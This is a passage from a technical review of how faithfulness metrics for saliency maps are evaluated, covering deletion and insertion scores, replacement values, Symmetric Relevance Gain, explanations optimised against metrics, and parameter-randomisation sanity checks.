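The same problem affects the correlations between metrics. For DeepSHAP, the AOPC for MIF removal had a correlation of 0.77 with the AOPC for LIF removal. A high AOPC is good when the most important pixels are removed first (MIF) but bad when the least important are removed first (LIF). Tomsett and colleagues do not mention reversing either sign. If they did not, the images on which DeepSHAP's maps scored best under MIF removal tended to be those on which they scored worst under LIF removal. We would expect this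 if some predictions are fragile and fall quickly whichever pixels are removed.

The methods' average rankings also changed. Under MIF removal, gradient × input ranked first with the mean colour and DeepSHAP ranked first with random colours. LIF removal gave the same order with both colours, but it reversed the MIF order, placing the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition at the top and gradient × input last.

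Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. First, edge-like maps give low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Second, gradient × input and DeepSHAP give some pixels negative values, and LIF removal takes those pixels out first. These methods did worse than random under LIF removal on the full test set but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 0.8. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise its confidence on those images.

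Tomsett and colleagues tested only one model on one dataset, so they present their results as an example of what can go wrong. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) builds on their test and proposes changes to classifier training to make the rankings more consistent.

### More metrics and more datasets

Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 saliency methods and eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Their metrics included deletion, insertion, IROF, infidelity, sensitivity-n and Impact Coverage. Most correlations between metrics were fairly low, which they take as a sign that the metrics measure different aspects of a saliency map.

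Versions of the same metric with different replacement values agreed better. These are the rank correlations on ImageNet, where insertion and deletion both process the most important pixels first:

| Metric | Constant and blur | Constant and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Insertion | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| IROF | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that versions of a metric with different replacement values are largely redundant, and recommend choosing one value in advance instead of testing many. Tomsett and colleagues had earlier found correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 between mean-colour and random-colour removal, and considered the variation fairly large.

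Neither set of correlations establishes whether the replacement value changes the ranking of methods. Both compare scores across images, one saliency method at a time, so fragile predictions alone could produce a high correlation. Two versions of a metric can identify the same images as easy and still rank the methods differently. Picard and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared methods directly, and the deletion ranking did change.

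Gevaert and colleagues also found strong negative correlations between MIF and LIF versions of a metric, and suggest measuring only one of them to save computation. A strong negative correlation makes one score predictable from the other, but the two versions agree about quality only if higher is better for one and lower is better for the other. It would be safer to check this before dropping one.

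The ranking also depended on the dataset. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image, and DeepSHAP is a related method that takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images by most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every metric. A published ranking may therefore not hold for someone else's images, even with the same metric.

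Gevaert and colleagues recommend that anyone choosing a method run a pilot study to find metrics with a high α and low correlations with each other. In their ImageNet pilot, they used 64 images and discarded every metric with an α below 0.3. A pilot saves effort, but users still need to consider what each metric measures.

### Deletion favours scattered maps and insertion favours smooth ones

The results of Vandersmissen and Oramas on ResNet-50 suggest why the two best-known scores disagree so often:

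| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 14.02% |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 | 0.129 | 0.166 | 47.05% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 14.96% |
| TAME | 0.611 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 27.45% |
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 | 66.26% |
| Sliding window | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 | 94.77% |
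| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 96.85% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 96.99% |

The four methods with the best insertion scores have the four worst deletion scores, and all produce smooth maps. AdaSISE is a variant of RISE that uses the network's own feature maps as masks, and TAME trains an extra component to combine feature maps. LRP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad instead give each pixel its own value, so their top pixels are often scattered.

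A simple model shows how this can happen. Take an image with ten patches of ten pixels each. The classifier recognises a patch if at least eight of its pixels are visible, and every recognised patch adds 0.1 to the target score. All the patches are equally important. A scattered map ranks one pixel from each patch, then a second from each, and so on. A compact map ranks all the pixels of one patch before it moves to the next. With the same replacement value for both metrics and a measurement after every ten pixels, the scores are:

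| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Compact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The scattered map scores better on deletion because removing three pixels from every patch is enough to stop the classifier recognising any of them. It scores worse on insertion because eight pixels must be restored in every patch before the classifier recognises them all. Neither map contains information that the other lacks, because all patches matter equally.

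Grid size in an occlusion pipeline should have a similar effect. A finer grid can produce a more detailed, less smooth map, which would tend to improve the deletion score but worsen the insertion score. When two methods use different grids, the difference between their scores may be partly due to the grids.

The replacement value also affects the ranking. ROAD removes the most important pixels first, as deletion does, but fills them in from their neighbours. Across the eight methods in the table above, ROAD's rank correlation is −0.33 with deletion and 0.90 with insertion. This is probably because ROAD can use intact neighbouring pixels to restore much of what was in a scattered hole, but not of what was in the middle of a large one. Filling with a constant colour may therefore overrate scattered maps, and filling from neighbours may overrate compact ones.

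Vandersmissen and Oramas also identify sparsity as a property that can strongly affect the scores. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, so if only a few pixels have high values, the multiplication darkens nearly everything else and the classifier fails, even if those pixels were the right ones. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so sparsity can affect them only indirectly, for example through ties. Vandersmissen and Oramas removed negative values from every map before scoring it, which can leave many pixels tied at zero.

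### Forty versions of the same test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice of settings can change a ranking. They scored the same saliency methods with 40 versions of the removal test on 100 ImageNet photographs. The versions combined four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000), two ResNet-50 networks with different training, and five replacement values:

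- the mean colour of the dataset
- the matching pixels of a random training image
- a single colour drawn from the image itself
- a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole
- a diffusion model, which generates realistic content for the hole.

MIF removal produced 17 different rankings and LIF removal produced 23. Here is how three of the methods compared in four of the tests:

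| Replacement and order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image, MIF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient size |
| Training image, LIF | LRP | Gradient size | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model, MIF | LRP | Gradient size | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model, LIF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient size |

Integrated Gradients drops from first to last when either the replacement or the removal order is changed, and returns to first when both are changed. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a method could look for the settings in which it wins.

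### How much does random removal hurt?

To compare the settings, Blücher and colleagues introduced the reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. The evaluator removes segments in random order, records the target score after each removal and takes the area under the curve. Averaged over random orders π,

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{AUC}(\pi)\right]$$

R-OMS removes segments in random order as a control for an ordinary deletion test, and is used here to describe the test itself. A low R-OMS means the model's confidence falls sharply no matter which segments are removed.

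The replacement value had the largest effect on R-OMS, with a typical spread of 0.188 between the best and worst options. The spread was 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the choice of model and 0.037 for the shape of the segments. Filling in pixels with the diffusion model gave the highest R-OMS. Pixels from a random training image, although real, gave low scores because they contradict the rest of the photograph. One of the two ResNet-50 networks remained confident when mean-coloured patches covered much of the image, which Blücher and colleagues attribute to the altered images it was trained on. A replacement that looks strange to people may therefore not disrupt a particular model.

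They regard a high R-OMS as a sign of a reliable test, and some evidence supports this. In tests with low R-OMS, the random ranking did better than established methods in both removal orders. In tests with high R-OMS, the MIF rankings agreed with each other. But R-OMS doesn't distinguish a replacement that avoids strange images from one that fails to remove the evidence. A replacement that left every pixel unchanged would get the highest possible score. A high score for the diffusion model is ambiguous for the same reason, since the model may redraw the object it was supposed to remove.

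R-OMS also limits how much a map can improve on the random curve. For MIF removal, the limit is the R-OMS itself, because the target score cannot fall below 0. For LIF removal, it is 1 − R-OMS. If the random area is 0.2, a map can gain at most 0.2 in the MIF test but up to 0.8 in the LIF test. Methods then score close together in the MIF test, and small disturbances can change their order. In the 40 versions, the gaps between methods grew with R-OMS under MIF removal (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with it under LIF removal (−0.92).

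### Symmetric Relevance Gain

Blücher and colleagues' solution is to add the two improvements over the random curve. With MIF and LIF now standing for the areas under the two removal curves,

$$\text{SRG} = (\text{R-OMS} - \text{MIF}) + (\text{LIF} - \text{R-OMS}) = \text{LIF} - \text{MIF}$$

The random area cancels, leaving the Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG). Pihlgren and Främling used SRG to compare occlusion pipelines. The highest possible score is 1 for any replacement value.

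The difference between the LIF and MIF areas (the SRG) is more stable because a harsher replacement lowers both curves. Suppose a map has a LIF area of 0.60 and a MIF area of 0.20, and a harsher replacement lowers each by 0.15. The map now scores worse on LIF and better on MIF, but its SRG is still 0.40. In the example with ten patches, subtraction also removed the advantage of scattered or compact maps, giving both maps an SRG of zero.

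SRG produced seven different rankings across the 40 versions, compared with 17 and 23 for the separate orders. The SRG rankings differed in how they ordered neighbouring methods and methods near the bottom. LRP's SRG had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across the versions, compared with 0.10 for its MIF gain and 0.11 for its LIF gain. This is strong evidence that SRG depends less on the settings, although the comparison used only 100 images and did not include RISE or Grad-CAM.

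The replacement's effect cancels only to the extent that it is the same on both curves, and the CIFAR-10 accuracies of Rong and colleagues suggested that it may not be. SRG still gives higher scores to maps made with the same replacement value as the test. When the test used simple inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 if computed with inpainting and 0.40 if computed with the mean colour. Both beat LRP, which scored 0.35, but the 0.07 difference between them is large enough to decide many comparisons.

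Blücher and colleagues conclude from this benchmark that occlusion-based maps are more faithful than pixel-wise ones. Their results support this for Shapley values, but two occlusion methods that need less computation scored below LRP. These methods, which remove one segment from the intact image or add one to an empty image, scored 0.33 and 0.25.

Like any insertion-minus-deletion score, SRG can be the same for two maps with different insertion and deletion areas, so an evaluator still needs both areas. SRG's stability and ROAD's consistency do not prove that their rankings are correct.

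### Metrics that disagree without being wrong

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that many metrics disagree because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a heatmap does not specify what it means. It could mean that hiding the red area would change the output, that the red area is enough by itself to produce the output, or that the colours predict how much hiding each area would change the output. Anyone designing a metric has to choose which of these meanings to test.

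A metric can be described by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in favour of the saliency map, and how to combine the results.

| Metric | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Top-ranked regions replaced | The target score falls | Mean |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred copy | The target score is high | Area (a weighted mean) |
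| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The change matches the map's prediction | Mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size replaced | The change follows the summed saliency | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues prove with a small example that metrics can reverse a ranking even when every calculation is exact. A model has four input features and a score of 20 for the intact input. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They test three attribution vectors, which assign a value to each feature, by their infidelity and by hiding or keeping the two features with the highest values:

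| Attribution values | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two are hidden (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three metrics. The values 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, so their infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce very little of the score, and removing features 3 and 4 lowers it more than removing features 1 and 2. More data would not change this result, because the features interact and the three metrics test different combinations of them.

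If no single metric is correct, the choice has to depend on how people will use the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with credit denials, where US law requires lenders to give the applicant the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The Shapley ranking is therefore defensible if the notice is meant to divide responsibility, but it omits the most useful reasons if the notice is meant to help applicants find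 errors worth correcting.

### Or are the metrics just unreliable?

Others draw a harsher conclusion from the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

The best evidence for this view comes from cases where the metrics test the same claim. MIF removal tests whether hiding the top-ranked regions lowers the score. Few people running this test have a reason to fill the hidden regions with grey rather than random colours, or to use 100 segments rather than 500, but Blücher and colleagues got 17 rankings by varying such settings. Tomsett and colleagues found that LIF removal favoured an edge detector, whose output does not depend on the model. That result is hard to defend as a different but equally good understanding of faithfulness.

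Even perfect measurement would not make all metrics agree, which is the strongest point in favour of Shanklin and colleagues' account. For the classifier that needs only one of a car's two wheels, either wheel is sufficient but neither is necessary, and a metric that did not distinguish sufficient from necessary evidence would be less informative. Researchers who require all metrics to agree could therefore discard the ones that detect redundant evidence.

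The two views are compatible because they explain different disagreements. Two rankings can both be right if they differ because one test hides regions and the other shows them alone, but artefacts are the more likely cause when a ranking changes with the fill colour. The stability of SRG supports this, since so much variation would not have disappeared if all 40 versions measured different but equally valid properties.

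Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value can be part of the question being asked or part of how the answer is measured. A radiologist who asks how a classifier would respond if a lesion were healthy tissue has a reason to fill the region with healthy tissue, and a different result with black pixels would not be evidence against the saliency map. An evaluator who chose black because it was the software's default has no such reason, and should check whether the ranking stays the same with other values.

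## Can a map score well without being faithful?

A map can score well without being faithful, especially if someone has optimised it for the score. Deletion and insertion measure whether altering the marked pixels changes the model's output, but not why it changes. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes a badly wrong map called Fake-CAM that can outperform leading methods on existing metrics. Some methods resemble a metric closely enough to gain an advantage on it, though most methods are not designed to fool metrics.

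### Maps made by the operation that tests them

RISE and other occlusion methods hide parts of an image and record the target score, as the deletion metric does. Gradient methods instead measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the pixels, so the metric resembles occlusion methods more closely.

This may be fair. If people want to know what happens when parts of an image disappear, the occlusion map should score better, because an occlusion method, unlike a gradient method, measures that effect.

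In the extreme case, the explanation and the metric are the same calculation. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, argue that no explanation can beat single-feature occlusion on two metrics. One checks whether removing the top-ranked feature changes the predicted class. The other correlates each feature's importance with the effect of removing it alone, and occlusion gets a perfect 1.0 because it defines importance as that effect. (The claim about the predicted class is only safe with two classes. With three, hiding one region might leave the target at 0.40, still ahead of two rivals at 0.30, while hiding another leaves it at 0.45, behind a rival at 0.50.)

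RISE is less closely related to deletion, because it averages over random masks while deletion removes pixels in a fixed order. Sharing an operation with the metric doesn't guarantee the best score either. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared RISE with ten other methods on 3,000 ImageNet images. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.480 for insertion, below Grad-CAM's 0.563, and its deletion score of 0.125 was worse than Integrated Gradients' 0.065.

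The advantage is unfair when the map and the test share an artefact. Suppose that blacking out a patch of sky lowers the "car" score by 0.3 only because the classifier reacts to the black square, and that blurring the same patch changes nothing. An occlusion map made with black would rank the sky high, and so would score better on a deletion test that also uses black than a gradient map that ignored the sky.

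Picard and colleagues note that some black-box explanation methods, like the metrics, need a replacement value. In Blücher and colleagues' benchmark, Shapley values scored higher when they used the same replacement value as the test. Testing an occlusion map with a value that the method did not use is therefore fairer, although the map and the test would both still work by hiding regions.

### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

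If a metric measures the quality of an explanation, it makes sense to search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable if such a search is possible, and they tried it with a version of RoBERTa that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

They combined two metrics. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC applied to words. Sufficiency is the average gap that remains between the score and that of the full sentence as words return to an empty one, most important first. For a sentence of *L* words, write $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ for the sentence without its top *l* words and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ for those *l* words alone. When we subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness, the full sentence's score cancels:

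$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left(f_c(\hat{x}^{(l)}) - f_c(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\right)$$

This is insertion minus deletion, applied to words.

The sentences averaged 19 words, and 19 words have about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ possible rankings. But the score is a sum over steps, and each step depends only on which words are in the top *l*, so it is possible to score a ranking before it is complete. Zhou and Shah used this property in a beam search:

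1. Try every word as the most important one.
2. Keep the 100 partial rankings with the best scores so far.
3. Extend each of them with every remaining word, and again keep the best 100.
4. Continue until every word has a rank.

For 19 words, this means scoring fewer than 16,000 partial rankings. The search may miss the best ranking, but it clearly beat the usual methods:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
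|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Occlusion ranks only fifth, so a method that is optimal for one removal metric can be mediocre on another. The search took 4.37 seconds, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step cut this to 0.38 seconds and still gave a difference of 0.697.

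Zhou and Shah looked for signs of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it, and found few. The search explanations needed the fewest removals to change the predicted class (25.2% of the words, against 28.1% for LIME), even though the search had not optimised for this. They also kept the best scores after substantial random noise was added to their rankings, which suggests that the scores did not depend on a few coincidences in those rankings.

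In another check, Zhou and Shah planted words or sentences that determined the label and retrained the model. Both the search and LIME found every planted single word. When only one class had planted sentences, the search put 92% of the planted words at the top, compared with 84% for LIME. When both classes had them, the figures were 67% for the search and 72% for LIME. Zhou and Shah explain that the one-class version closely matches the metric, because removing the planted words undoes the change that created the class.

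They conclude that practitioners should use the search. They also point out that anyone can turn an explanation method into a metric. For instance, a metric that scored maps by their distance from LIME's would always rank LIME first. They therefore want researchers to show that explanations help people with a practical task.

Their evidence supports using the search on short sentences, but an optimiser has far more freedom with a photograph. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and a mask over them can form shapes that are not in the image.

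### Training a network to optimise the curves

Ra-NEM, the method that Møller and colleagues trained on the insertion and deletion curves, uses a second network and leaves the classifier unchanged. The second network reads the classifier's internal features and gives every pixel an importance value. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random number *k* and keep the top *k* pixels.
2. Replace the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or noise, chosen at random.
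3. Run the classifier, and adjust the second network to raise the probability of the class predicted for the intact image.

Since every *k* is equally likely, the average probability over many choices of *k* is the area under the insertion curve. A hard cutoff at *k* has no useful gradient, so a smooth cutoff is used to compute gradients. Random noise is also added to the importance values so that training covers other rankings.

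Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet images and evaluated on 1,000 others. Its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), which optimises a map separately for each image, was scored only on the three convolutional networks, where it averaged 0.455 and Ra-NEM averaged 0.490.

Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers but only fifth on VGG16, so training on the metric did not guarantee first place. Møller and colleagues attribute this to Ra-NEM predicting each new map without testing it on the classifier, which sometimes leads it to pick the wrong area. Without that testing, Ra-NEM takes about 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.8 for RISE.

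Ra-NEM's advantage also depends on the replacement value. On ConvNeXt, it led RISE by 0.199 when the test used zeros but by only 0.063 when the test used blur. It came first with all three values tested, but its training had used all three.

Møller and colleagues also ran two other checks:

- Counting how much of the image they had to remove before the predicted class changed, they found that Ra-NEM needed 16.8% on ResNet50, compared with 24.2% for RISE. This supports the ranking, but it is another removal test that uses zeros.
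- Average Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Ra-NEM had the best average on 100 images, 0.152 against IBA's 0.189. On the three networks that both methods explained, its average was 0.184, so the two were nearly equal. A map that was the same for every image would score perfectly on this test, so stability is weak evidence of faithfulness.

*Learn to Rank* also learns to produce importance rankings, and reports that three refinement steps at test time improved every metric. More optimisation evidently improves the scores, but the scores cannot show whether the maps become more faithful.

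### Restoring the output by a different route

Zhang and McMillan tested what happens when a saliency map is optimised only for the insertion score. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), fits five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of each image. It adjusts the masks to raise the target logit, then averages them to produce the saliency map. The ordinary insertion test then uses that map's pixel ranking.

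EQO got the highest insertion scores in the study. To find out how, Zhang and McMillan looked inside the classifier at its channels, each of which detects one kind of feature. They proceeded as follows:

1. On the intact image, find the channel in the last feature block whose removal lowers the target probability most, and set it to zero. Repeat until the probability has halved.
2. Run the insertion test again with those channels still at zero.
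3. Divide the new insertion score by the original one to get ρ.

If ρ is 0.4, the map keeps 40% of its insertion score without the channels that supported the original prediction. A value near 1 means that the altered images hardly depend on those channels, so the classifier must be reaching the same answer through other features. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. These are some of the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

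| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 0.382 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.335 |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 0.422 |

EQO kept 82% of its score, while the eleven established methods kept between 34% and 46%. On VGG16, EQO's ρ was 0.793, and the other methods' ranged from 0.339 to 0.418. When the same number of randomly chosen channels were zeroed on VGG16, every method kept about 99% or more of its score, so the effect depended on which channels were zeroed, not only on how many.

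EQO had the worst deletion score, but its insertion score was so high that it still ranked first on insertion minus deletion. Someone who reported only the combined score would have chosen it.

A second test started from an entirely black image and used EQO to try to make the classifier predict each of the other 999 classes. On ResNet50, it succeeded for 97.1% of them. The image contained no evidence for these classes, but a mask that mixes black with the replacement colour in different proportions can create a pattern of its own. EQO can therefore change the prediction through the mask's pattern alone. The insertion test uses only the order of the pixels, not these mixtures, so the result doesn't show how much of the insertion score came from such patterns.

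Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any update during optimisation that would move the classifier's internal activations further from their values on the intact image. With ClipGrad, success on the black image fell to 0.1%, ρ returned to the normal range, and the insertion score dropped to 0.590. That is still above Grad-CAM's score, but EQO's lead shrank by about 90%. Some of the lost score may have been legitimate, since the restriction can also block useful changes.

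A high ρ could also arise because EQO maximises the logit, so its altered images may favour the target class by a wider margin than the photograph does. With a wide margin, the probability can stay high after the classifier loses important channels. The measurements of internal activations on VGG16 do not rule this out. EQO's activations had a squared difference from those of the intact image of 3.619, three times that of Integrated Gradients, but were closer to them in direction (a cosine similarity of 0.344 against 0.260). The text, however, describes EQO's similarity as the lowest. Computing ρ from logits would help to settle whether the wider margin explains the high ρ.

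Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that every insertion step changes the internal activations somewhat, and that ρ has no threshold beyond which a map becomes unfaithful. Zeroing channels can also put a network into an unnatural state. On the vision transformer DeiT-Small, EQO scored 0.453 on a version of ρ based on image patches, slightly better than two established methods did, so the measure did not single EQO out. Zhang and McMillan tested plain colours and blur as replacement values, and suggest that filling holes from neighbouring pixels, as ROAD does, may limit rerouting.

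Møller and colleagues do not report a test for rerouting, so we don't know whether Ra-NEM benefits from it. Ra-NEM probably has less opportunity to benefit than EQO, because it has to predict a ranking for an unseen image, while EQO can tailor its masks to each image.

### Training the classifier to score better

One can also change the classifier instead of the map. In *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on its usual task while also rewarding good insertion and deletion scores for its LIME or Grad-CAM maps. They did not change the explanation methods.

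On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with Grad-CAM, both scores improved for 57.8% of the images and both worsened for 6.9%, compared with 34.6% and 11.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. With suitable settings, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Sensitivity-n also improved, although the training had not rewarded it.

The higher scores may reflect more faithful maps. If the training makes a classifier rely on a few clearly separated regions, a simple map can describe it more accurately. But the training also makes the classifier more robust to missing pixels, which raises the insertion score of almost any ranking. The same robustness should worsen the deletion score, so the improvement in deletion is better evidence of faithfulness. An evaluator could check for this effect by scoring random rankings on the classifier before and after fine-tuning.

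As with fine-tuning on random holes, even a genuine improvement applies only to the new classifier.

### Does the map depend on the model at all?

The parameter-randomisation test also needs no human labels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones and recomputed the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the classifier learned. They randomised the layers either cumulatively, from output to input, or one at a time.

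Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were changed. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps whatever happened to the weights, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector.

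For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but only if the calculation kept the positive and negative signs. The bird in the photograph remained recognisable by eye, or with absolute values, because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a digit on a background of zeros, the background gets a value of zero whatever the weights are, so the digit shows up even in a random network's map.

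Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, even though the label was unrelated to the digit's shape.

Failing the test is strong evidence against a map, but passing is only weak evidence for it. Random noise generated from the classifier's weights would pass easily. The test is also unlikely to detect rerouting, because EQO finds its masks by following the classifier's gradients, which depend on the weights.

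Ra-NEM passed the randomisation test, with an average correlation of 0.051 between its original and randomised maps. This doesn't rule out that it has learned a shortcut such as outlining the main object, although Møller and colleagues conclude that it does. Ra-NEM's second network takes the classifier's internal features as input, and randomising the classifier's weights scrambles those features. A network that had learned only to outline objects could no longer outline them, so its maps would change too.

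*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound this test. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. The paper instead used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed in this setting, so the paper finds no reason in the test to prefer either. It still accepts that a map should depend on the model it explains.

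*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the version that starts at the output. One problem with this order is that the lower layers, which detect edges, stay intact until late in the process, so a map can legitimately keep its edges. Zhang and McMillan found that, for a photograph of a sea lion, a ClipGrad variant's map lost the animal's overall structure before it lost the edges.

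The correlation also can't rank the methods that pass. A noisy map changes a lot whenever anything changes, so its correlation is near zero even if it was a poor explanation.

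## Do the scores agree with known ground truth and with human performance?

The evidence is limited and mostly unfavourable. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) applied four faithfulness metrics to maps that were correct by construction, and none of the metrics gave them a perfect score. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found that maps with better deletion scores did not help people predict a classifier's output any better.

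Comparisons with ground truth and human performance need careful interpretation because some metrics should not give a correct map a perfect score, and a map can be faithful to the model without being useful to anyone.

### How to build a case with a known answer

To test a metric, researchers need a case where they know what the model relied on. They can then score the correct saliency map alongside wrong ones and check that the correct map scores best.

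One way to get a known ground truth is to control what the model can learn. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) does this by labeling written reviews positive or negative at random, then changing every article (a, an or the) to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. People sometimes read attention weights as an explanation, but this model's weights gave the articles only 8.6% of the total, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

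This experiment exposes a bad explanation. One could test a metric the same way by checking that it scores a map of the articles above the attention weights. Lin and colleagues' adversarial patches and Zhou and Shah's planted words use the same idea.

### Correct maps from decision trees

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose a decision tree, a model simple enough to follow step by step. It compares one pixel at a time with a threshold, and each result determines which pixel it tests next. The pixels on the path to a prediction are exactly the ones the tree used, so a map of them should be correct.

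They trained trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. One set has a black background. The other has photographs of textures behind the shapes, and comes from the group's earlier paper *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023). The tree has to predict a number that depends on how many circles, squares and crosses ($n_c$, $n_s$ and $n_x$) the image contains:

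$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}n_c\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}n_s\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}n_x\right)$$

For one circle, two squares and one cross, this gives 1/2 + 0 + 1/6 = 0.67. These are the average scores of the correct maps on 2,000 test images from each set:

| Metric | Score expected for a correct map | Black background | Textured background |
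|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Region Perturbation is the AOPC metric of Samek and colleagues. Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate correlate the importance of the altered pixels with the change in the output. Faithfulness Estimate alters one region at a time. The study did not test the deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues.

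Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use, which is the verdict that Shanklin and colleagues quote. They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to out-of-distribution inputs. (They say that all four metrics got worse, but Region Perturbation rose slightly.)

The results are weaker evidence than they look because the expected scores are questionable. Region Perturbation is the average drop in the output, so if the tree predicts 0.50 for an image, the score cannot exceed 0.50, even if removing the map's top region immediately brings the output down to 0.

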